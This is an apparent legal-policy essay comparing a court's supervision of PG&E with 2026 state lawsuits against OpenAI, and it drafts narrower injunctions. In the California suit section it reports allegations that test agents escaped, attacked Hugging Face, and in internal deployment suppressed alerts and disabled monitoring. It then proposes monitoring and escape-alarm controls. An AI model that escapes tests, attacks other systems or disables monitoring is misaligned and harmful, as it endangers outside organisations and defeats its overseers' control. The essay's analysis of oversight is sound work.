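In April 2019 Alsup settled for much less demanding conditions. PG&E had to obey existing tree-clearance laws and meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, which the company expected to cost between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. It also had to keep accurate records, report to the monitor every month and accept unannounced inspections. It could not pay dividends until it complied with the clearance rules. Alsup urged the company to turn off dangerous lines in windstorms but did not order it to.

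PG&E had resisted shutoffs, then carried out eight that year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020) reports that crews afterwards found 365 fallen trees and limbs on the lines, 291 of which, by PG&E's own account, would probably have caused sparks. No one died and no home burned that season in a fire started by the company's local distribution lines, although one of its high-voltage transmission lines apparently started a large fire. The judge had no engineering training, but he had pressed for a measure that worked. These figures leave out the harm the shutoffs did to people who lost power.

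The monitor's inspections were also useful. In 2019 his team checked more than 550 miles of line in areas of high fire risk. On stretches that PG&E's contractors had just inspected, the team found 3,280 risky trees the contractors had missed. In ten cases PG&E had recorded a tree as dealt with when nobody had dealt with it. Alsup concluded that the company's inspection reports were "a mere courtroom prop".

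In April 2020 Alsup ordered PG&E to employ its own inspectors and imposed several other new terms. The company objected that the terms would make the grid less safe, and he put them on hold. He later approved much milder terms that PG&E, the prosecutors and the monitor had proposed together, as Courthouse News reported. This was close to the supervised negotiation that Sabel and Simon had described. The final terms required at least thirty in-house inspectors, and Alsup later wished he had required more.

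After another fatal fire, Alsup considered ordering PG&E to take account of trees tall enough to hit a line when choosing which lines to turn off. According to RCRC, an association of rural counties, the CPUC and the state's emergency services office warned that this could roughly double the number of shutoffs in many areas. Alsup suspected PG&E of "sleight-of-hand" in presenting the effects, but he deferred to the agencies and only recommended the change. He also didn't want an order to give PG&E a "Get-Out-of-Jail-Free" card for future lawsuits.

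If an AI company's chatbot passed a court's test and then harmed someone, the company could similarly tell a jury that a judge had approved its safeguards. Alsup addressed a similar problem in his 2019 terms, which stated that meeting the targets in the wildfire plan would not excuse a violation of the clearance laws. An order on chatbots should also state that passing the test is no defence to other claims.

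### "I must acknowledge failure"

A few days before the probation ended, Alsup wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that he had tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E but "must acknowledge failure." During its probation, the company had started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures. He called the company "a continuing menace to California" and estimated that it was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree work.

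He blamed PG&E's reliance on contractors and a culture of keeping the power on. After customers complained about the 2019 shutoffs, the company had loosened its criteria for turning off lines. In 2020 a tree fell on a line that was still live and started a fire that killed four people. In July 2021 PG&E left a faulty line on for hours, although the only customer still receiving power had a battery backup. A tree leaning on the line started the second-largest wildfire in California's history.

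The death toll makes the court's supervision look worse than it was. The fires of 2017 and 2018 account for at least 107 of the 113 deaths and about 22,000 of the burned structures, and Alsup did not impose his tree conditions until April 2019. "Failure" therefore describes PG&E's rehabilitation better than it describes everything the court did. The timing does not prove that the conditions saved lives, since the number of deaths depends heavily on the wind and on how many people live nearby.

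The case supports each side in part. The January 2019 plan had the faults that Fuller and Horowitz would have predicted, because Alsup set a target of zero without considering how it would affect the rest of the web. But the regulators had the expertise he lacked, and the backlog had still grown for decades under their supervision. He was most effective when he sent someone to check whether the company had done the work listed in its records. A judge in an AI case could do the same, for example by having a monitor rerun a sample of the company's reported safety tests.

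Alsup also had more power than most judges would have in a case against an AI company. PG&E was on criminal probation, and he could add conditions without finding that it had broken the existing ones. In an ordinary civil case, the state would have to win or settle before a judge could impose such conditions.

### Experts, masters and tutorials

A judge who wants technical help can get it in several ways:

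- **Court-appointed expert.** Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can choose an expert directly or ask both sides for names. The expert tells both sides what they found, and both can question them under oath. In most civil cases the parties share the cost as the judge directs.
- **Special master.** Within the limits of Rule 53, a master could settle the details of a test or hear disputes about compliance.
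- **Technical adviser.** An adviser explains the subject to the judge, much as a tutor would, but does not give evidence. The parties may not know what the adviser said, so they may be unable to correct a mistake.
- **Tutorial.** Both sides teach the judge the basics before the arguments start. Alsup held one on climate science in 2018, in a case against oil companies.

Judges have rarely used the first of these. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, reported in 1993 that about a fifth of the federal trial judges who answered their survey had ever appointed an expert. The judges mostly thought few cases needed one, and they preferred to leave the evidence to the two sides. The survey is more than thirty years old, so it is only a rough guide to what judges would do in an AI case.

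State courts have similar tools. In California, where the state has sued OpenAI, a judge can appoint an expert under the evidence code and send some questions to a referee, whose job resembles a special master's.

An expert can help with only some questions. At Judge Tjoflat's imagined *LabMD* hearing, a third expert could have told the judge which side had the facts right. But the order would still have lacked a standard, and an expert who supplied one would have been creating a new duty for the company. Courts would do much better to bring in the expert before the judge signs the order. If the order covered a chatbot, the expert could estimate how many harmless conversations a stricter limit would block, and the judge could then choose the limit.

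Chayes noticed that the experts and masters whom judges appointed to provide information often ended up mediating between the parties, and sometimes deciding disputes. Sabel and Simon describe a failed mediation in which a master met each interested group separately and wrote a plan meant to address all their concerns. Nearly every group attacked it, and the judge felt he had to reject it. The groups might have compromised if they had heard one another's reasons. In a later case about medical care in California's prisons, the two sides chose not to use a master so they could deal with each other directly.

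### Courts and regulators

PG&E's argument that regulators would do the job better deserves a proper comparison:

| | Court | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | A judge and a few clerks, plus anyone the judge appoints | Permanent specialists, if the legislature pays for them |
| Starting a case | Waits for someone to sue | Can inspect companies and write rules without waiting |
| Reach | The parties to the case | The whole industry |
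| Continuity | Lasts as long as the order | Permanent, though new leaders can change its policy |
| Independence | Federal judges serve for life, but many state judges face elections | Politicians choose its leaders, and it may grow too close to the industry |

Regulators clearly have more staff and wider reach than courts. Judge Biedscheid left several social media features to legislators partly because he could bind only Meta, and Judge Mehta did not want to become a central planner for Google. A regulator could apply the same chatbot test to every company.

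It is less clear whether regulators offer more continuity than courts. Alsup thought the law probably limited PG&E's probation to five years, and he would not try to extend it unless the prosecutors asked. They declined, ABC10 reported, so his supervision ended with the company years behind on its tree work. A regulator could have continued supervising the company. But regulators can also change their minds, as the FTC did over Rytr.

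Courts do best on independence. Chayes argued that judges are harder for an industry to capture than agencies, because judges hear many kinds of case while an agency deals with the same companies every day. A judge and an agency can reach very different views of the same company, as they did at the end of PG&E's probation. Dalton (2022) reported in *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* that, while Alsup was calling the company a menace, the state awarded it a safety certificate because it had met the statutory requirements. Both could be right, because meeting those requirements doesn't guarantee that a company won't start fires.

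### Where a court could find its standards

Judges can sometimes borrow a standard instead of inventing one. In the cases Sabel and Simon studied, courts measured prisons against the standards of the American Correctional Association, and schools against test scores and the rules of accrediting bodies. The association and the accrediting bodies had spent years working out what a decent prison or school should provide. Courts do not yet have a comparable standard for how often a chatbot may flirt with a teenager.

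Legislation could help fill the gap. In PG&E's case, the legislature required the company to have a wildfire plan. The company wrote the targets and submitted them to the CPUC, and Alsup made them binding conditions of probation. The statute and the plan gave him numbers he could not have worked out himself. His court added inspections and a ban on dividends.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, could serve a similar purpose for AI. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit, and the state does not approve the framework before it takes effect. A company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

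A judge who ordered a company to "follow its published framework" would therefore be relying on a document that the company could weaken. In federal court, Rule 65(d) would also bar the order from referring to an outside document. The judge should copy the relevant tests and limits into the order, with a date, and approve any later changes. This works only if the framework contains tests and limits. If it says only that the company will take "appropriate" precautions, the order would have the same problem as the one in *LabMD*. Because SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, it would also provide little help with the New Mexico clause.

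If a law required outside auditors to test every large developer's systems each year, courts could compare failure rates across companies. A judge could see whether one company's chatbot was unusually bad or the whole industry had the same problem, which would make it easier to choose a limit that a competent company could meet. Audits would also reduce the need for court orders, since some companies would fix their faults after a bad result. But a fine of $1 million matters little to a company worth hundreds of billions, and some would probably pay it and carry on. The audit results would then be the evidence in a request for an injunction against those companies.

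## The orders sought against OpenAI

By early December 2026, at least ten US states were suing OpenAI in their own courts, and all of them were seeking orders that would change how the company works. Apparently no court had yet ruled on any of these requests.

| Plaintiff | Filed | What the state objects to | Orders sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | 1 June, with a motion on 28 September | ChatGPT's effects on users, and OpenAI's claims that it is safe | No new models without third-party guardrails, no ChatGPT for minors, no misleading safety claims |
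| Eight states | 14 October | Much the same | Changes to ChatGPT and, in some suits, limits on self-improving models |
| California | 16 November | Agents that escaped from tests and attacked other computers | An injunction and abatement, meaning an end to the danger |

### Florida's complaint and its motion

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected children's data while OpenAI advertised it as safe. He wanted three permanent orders:

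- OpenAI must stop the practices described in the complaint that violate Florida's consumer protection and nuisance laws.
- It must not collect data from children under 13 unless it meets five conditions, such as getting a parent's verifiable consent.
- It must stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

The first order would be hard to enforce as written because it refers back to the complaint, which Florida's rule on injunctions, like the federal rule, forbids. The data order would be much easier to enforce. Its steps come from the federal children's privacy rules, and a checker could see whether a parent had received a notice. But its last condition, "reasonable procedures" to protect the data, would be open to the same argument as the order in *LabMD*.

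None of these orders would stop OpenAI from building models, but in September Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction that could do so while the case continued. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, he wants to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without "third-party guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Stan (2026) adds in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier wants to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

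Much of Uthmeier's evidence for the motion concerns agents that attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, after he filed the complaint, and the complaint is about what ChatGPT does to Floridians. OpenAI could object that an injunction has to fit the claims in the suit. Uthmeier could amend his complaint, or argue that a company that cannot control its agents cannot control ChatGPT either.

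Uthmeier also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed slowing down and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". However, supporting a rule for every company doesn't mean agreeing to an order against one. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Walker and Lotz also noted that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm, which would help OpenAI oppose an urgent order.

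OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. The pause ended on 1 October. It showed that OpenAI can stop training, but it lasted only six days, so we can infer little from it about how much OpenAI would lose by stopping until a trial ends.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in the summer. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) notes that Florida's complaint refers to the federal children's privacy law. Florida said it was suing only under state law and called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Digital Policy Alert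 (2026), a database of government actions on technology, lists Florida's motion as still under deliberation.

### The eight October suits

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on the same day. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's filing cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

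The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and protect users better. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values.

OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it already has better protections for young users than many competitors. It has parental controls and break reminders, and in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. A judge may see less need for an order if these measures work. The companies in the Dutch case over Grok made a similar argument, which failed after one successful test.

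### California's suit over escaped agents

California's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards during experiments, and that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation.

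He wants an injunction, abatement of the alleged public nuisance, disgorgement (giving up profits from the unlawful conduct) and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report. Neither that report nor Boone's mentions a specific technical measure he wants a judge to order.

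The penalties depend heavily on what a judge counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in that attack | About 17,600 | $88 million |

Counting each customer OpenAI misled could produce a much larger total. Otherwise, even the last figure is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction matters more.

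Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI is not excused from the law because other companies have the same problem, but a judge may hesitate to restrict one company alone, as Biedscheid hesitated over Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll.

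Four nonprofits have tried to avoid that problem by suing five companies at once. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. But under that law, a private plaintiff, unlike an attorney general, must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

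### The laws the states rely on

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent them. The other nine states also rely on consumer protection laws. These laws work well against false advertising but less well against a dangerous product that the company describes honestly. If a judge only banned misleading safety claims, OpenAI could comply by deleting the claims without changing ChatGPT. To force a change to the product, a state has to prove that selling it in its current form is unfair, or use another law.

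California and Florida also rely on public nuisance. States like it because it is flexible and lets a judge order the company to remove the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful. The companies had to help pay to remove it. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products, partly because a company cannot control them after the sale.

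OpenAI can cite the Oklahoma ruling against Florida, but the argument is weaker because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time. The ruling is less useful against California, whose suit concerns the company's own experiments. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks strangers resembles a chemical leak from a factory, which is an ordinary nuisance. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face suffered a private injury and can sue for itself. California's answer is that anyone with an internet-connected computer could be attacked next.

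### Whether an order would restrict speech

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a public nuisance law that Minnesota had used to shut down a newspaper. OpenAI could argue that an order keeping minors off ChatGPT, or banning the chatbot from writing in the first person, also restricts speech in advance. Users have a right to read what software writes, even if the software itself has no free-speech rights.

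Florida could respond that ChatGPT is a product and that nobody is expressing anything when it produces a sentence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old who had killed himself, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression, although Justice Barrett doubted whether that would hold if an AI system made the choices.

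People ask chatbots about politics, religion and medicine, so a drafter should probably assume that the answers have some constitutional protection. Florida wants its order before the trial, which makes the order harder to defend because a judge has more freedom to ban statements that a trial has found unlawful. The ban on misleading safety claims is the easiest part to defend, because the Constitution does not protect deceptive advertising.

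California's suit raises fewer speech problems because breaking into a server is not speech. Florida's bar on development is harder to classify. OpenAI could compare a model to a printing press, and Florida could answer that the bar applies to how OpenAI builds the model, regardless of the model's output.

### Section 230

Section 230, one of Biedscheid's reasons for leaving Meta's algorithms alone, protects an online service from liability as a publisher, but only for information that someone else provided. The states can argue that it does not cover ChatGPT because ChatGPT writes its own sentences. OpenAI could reply that those sentences derive from other people's writing and the user's request, so an answer that summarises a web page is much like a search result.

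That reply is plausible for a quotation but weak for advice to a particular teenager about mixing drugs. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect content an AI system generates, but the Court did not decide this. Section 230 should not affect an order about agents attacking computers, because California would not be treating OpenAI as a publisher.

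### How far one state's order can reach

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue orders broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The decision interprets a law about federal courts, so it does not bind the state judges in these cases. The ruling would matter if one of the suits moved to federal court and stayed there.

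Even then, it might not help OpenAI much. The Court gave the example of a person who sues a neighbour over loud music. A judge can only order the neighbour to turn the music down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. Similarly, OpenAI cannot train a model safely for Florida alone, so an order about training would also affect users elsewhere. A judge can limit an order about the chatbot to Florida, because OpenAI can offer Floridians a different version of ChatGPT.

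State judges face a separate limit on controlling business in other states, and OpenAI has the better argument on this point. Florida wants to stop the company from developing models at all unless it meets a condition, even if no Floridian ever uses them. In June, Florida itself asked only to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". Florida could argue that a court with power over a company can tell it what to do elsewhere. It could also cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But that law covered pork sold in California.

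California has less of this problem because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but the state would still need to show how an order applied to tests run in data centres in other states.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call pre-emption. In the September ruling in Florida's favour, the judge rejected only "complete preemption", which turns a state claim into a federal one and lets a company move the case to federal court. OpenAI can still raise ordinary pre-emption as a defence in state court, for example by arguing that Florida's terms for children's data conflict with the federal privacy law. Florida would reply that it seeks the same protections that law provides.

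The federal government has also tried to limit state AI rules in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and Congress had apparently not passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026.

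Companies argue that fifty states could impose fifty conflicting standards on one model. States answer that someone has to act when Congress does not, and that fraud and nuisance laws apply to every business. Both points are reasonable, but the companies' argument is stronger against an order about training than against one about a chatbot's settings in one state. Trump's executive order said his proposed federal law should leave state child-safety protections in place, so the suits about children may be safer than California's.

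### The requests against the seven conditions

Here is how Florida's bar on development and California's request for abatement compare before anyone redrafts them:

| Condition | Florida's bar | California's abatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific order | No, because most of its words need definitions | Not until someone lists the measures |
| Measurable behaviour | Not until someone decides what the guardrails must prevent | Largely, because an agent either connected to an outside computer or did not |
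| Verification | Hard, because training happens out of public view | Possible with access to OpenAI's network records |
| Competent checker | Few people qualify, and many have worked for AI companies | More people qualify, because security firms test networks for a living |
| Survives updates | It covers every new model, including safer ones | A network rule covers any model, but a stronger model may find new ways out |
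| Judge can settle disputes | Only by choosing between experts | Often, by reading the records |
| Legal power | Doubtful for work outside Florida | Stronger, because OpenAI is based in California |

### A narrower order for Florida

"Guardrails" could mean filters on ChatGPT's replies, training that teaches a model to refuse, isolation of a test environment, or rules for staff. "Third-party" could mean that an outsider designs these measures, sells them to OpenAI or only checks them. OpenAI could buy a cheap filter from another company and say it had complied, since the phrase does not require the filter to work. "Developing" might cover a year of training or an afternoon spent fixing a fault. Under the *Taggart* standard, a court would not hold OpenAI in contempt if its reading of the order was reasonable.

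A narrower version could regulate release in Florida:

1. OpenAI may not offer a new or retrained model to people in Florida until outside testers have run 3,000 conversations designed to make it encourage or assist suicide or violence. No more than 20 may fail.
2. A conversation fails if ChatGPT urges the user to hurt themselves or someone else, explains how to do it, or helps plan an attack. Crisis support, news and fiction without usable instructions are allowed.
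3. The testers use ChatGPT as Floridians would receive it, with all its instructions and filters.
4. The judge chooses the testers from names that both sides propose. They may not have worked for OpenAI or a competitor in the past year, and OpenAI pays them through the court.

Urgent fixes would need an exception like the one in the update clause for Meta. The order's main drawback is that OpenAI could train and test any model it wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so this order would not have stopped them. The order also doesn't cover delusions or bad medical advice, which would need their own tests. OpenAI might withhold a better model from Florida rather than submit it, leaving Floridians with an older one that could be less safe.

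The ban on minors is clearer, but OpenAI would have to know who is a minor. According to the Florida Attorney General, people can use ChatGPT without an account, and children can enter a false date of birth. A more practical order would list the features required in OpenAI's teenage version and make OpenAI give that version to everyone in Florida it has not identified as an adult. A tester could check this by opening ChatGPT in Florida without logging in. However, this order would give up the protection of keeping teenagers away from the chatbot, and some adults would have to prove their age.

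Compliance with a ban on the first person would be easy to check, because software could search for "I" and "me". But the ban would also stop ChatGPT from drafting a cover letter, while allowing it to write "This assistant will always love you". The judge could instead forbid ChatGPT from claiming to be human or to have feelings for the user, but that order would not cover the friendly tone that the states also consider manipulative.

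### A narrower order for California

Before ordering abatement, a judge has to decide what the nuisance is. If it is the July attack, it has ended. If it is the way OpenAI runs its tests, the company can fix it. If it is the building of models that can hack, only stopping that work would remove it. "Loss of control" also needs a definition, because one agent opening a forbidden web page is much less serious than hundreds attacking a company for two and a half days.

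The repairable version would give a judge the most to work with:

1. OpenAI may not test an agent with its cyber safeguards removed or reduced on any system that has a route to the public internet.
2. A separate system, which the agents cannot change, records every attempt to connect to an outside computer and alerts a person on duty. If a connection succeeds, OpenAI must stop the test within an hour.
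3. Every three months, outside testers stage 181 escapes without warning. The alarm may miss no more than four.
4. OpenAI must tell the attorney general and any affected organisation within 72 hours of discovering an escape.

The first term sets a threshold of zero, which seems fair because OpenAI can disconnect these tests or not run them, though this would probably make research slower and more expensive. Passing the third term's test would show with 95% confidence that the alarm catches at least 95% of escapes like the staged ones. An alarm that catches 99% of them would pass about 96% of the time. An agent might still escape in a way that no tester had thought of.

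The one-hour limit could make a large difference. The agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face in roughly 60 hours, an average of about 290 an hour. If they had worked at a steady pace and the alarm had gone off immediately, OpenAI would have stopped them after about 300 actions under the limit.

The drawback of this order is that it would not protect against agents used outside the tests. OpenAI's staff and customers use agents that need the internet, and Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The order also would not make the models less prone to attack, so the public would depend on the barriers working.

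The eight states' requests about self-improving models would need to be narrowed even further. A model that writes some of the code for its successor might count as self-improving, and no agreed test demonstrates alignment with human values. A judge could require OpenAI to run listed tests on a model, and file the results, before using it to help build the next one. That order would be easy to enforce, but OpenAI could file poor results and use the model anyway, so the states would not get the assurance they had asked for.
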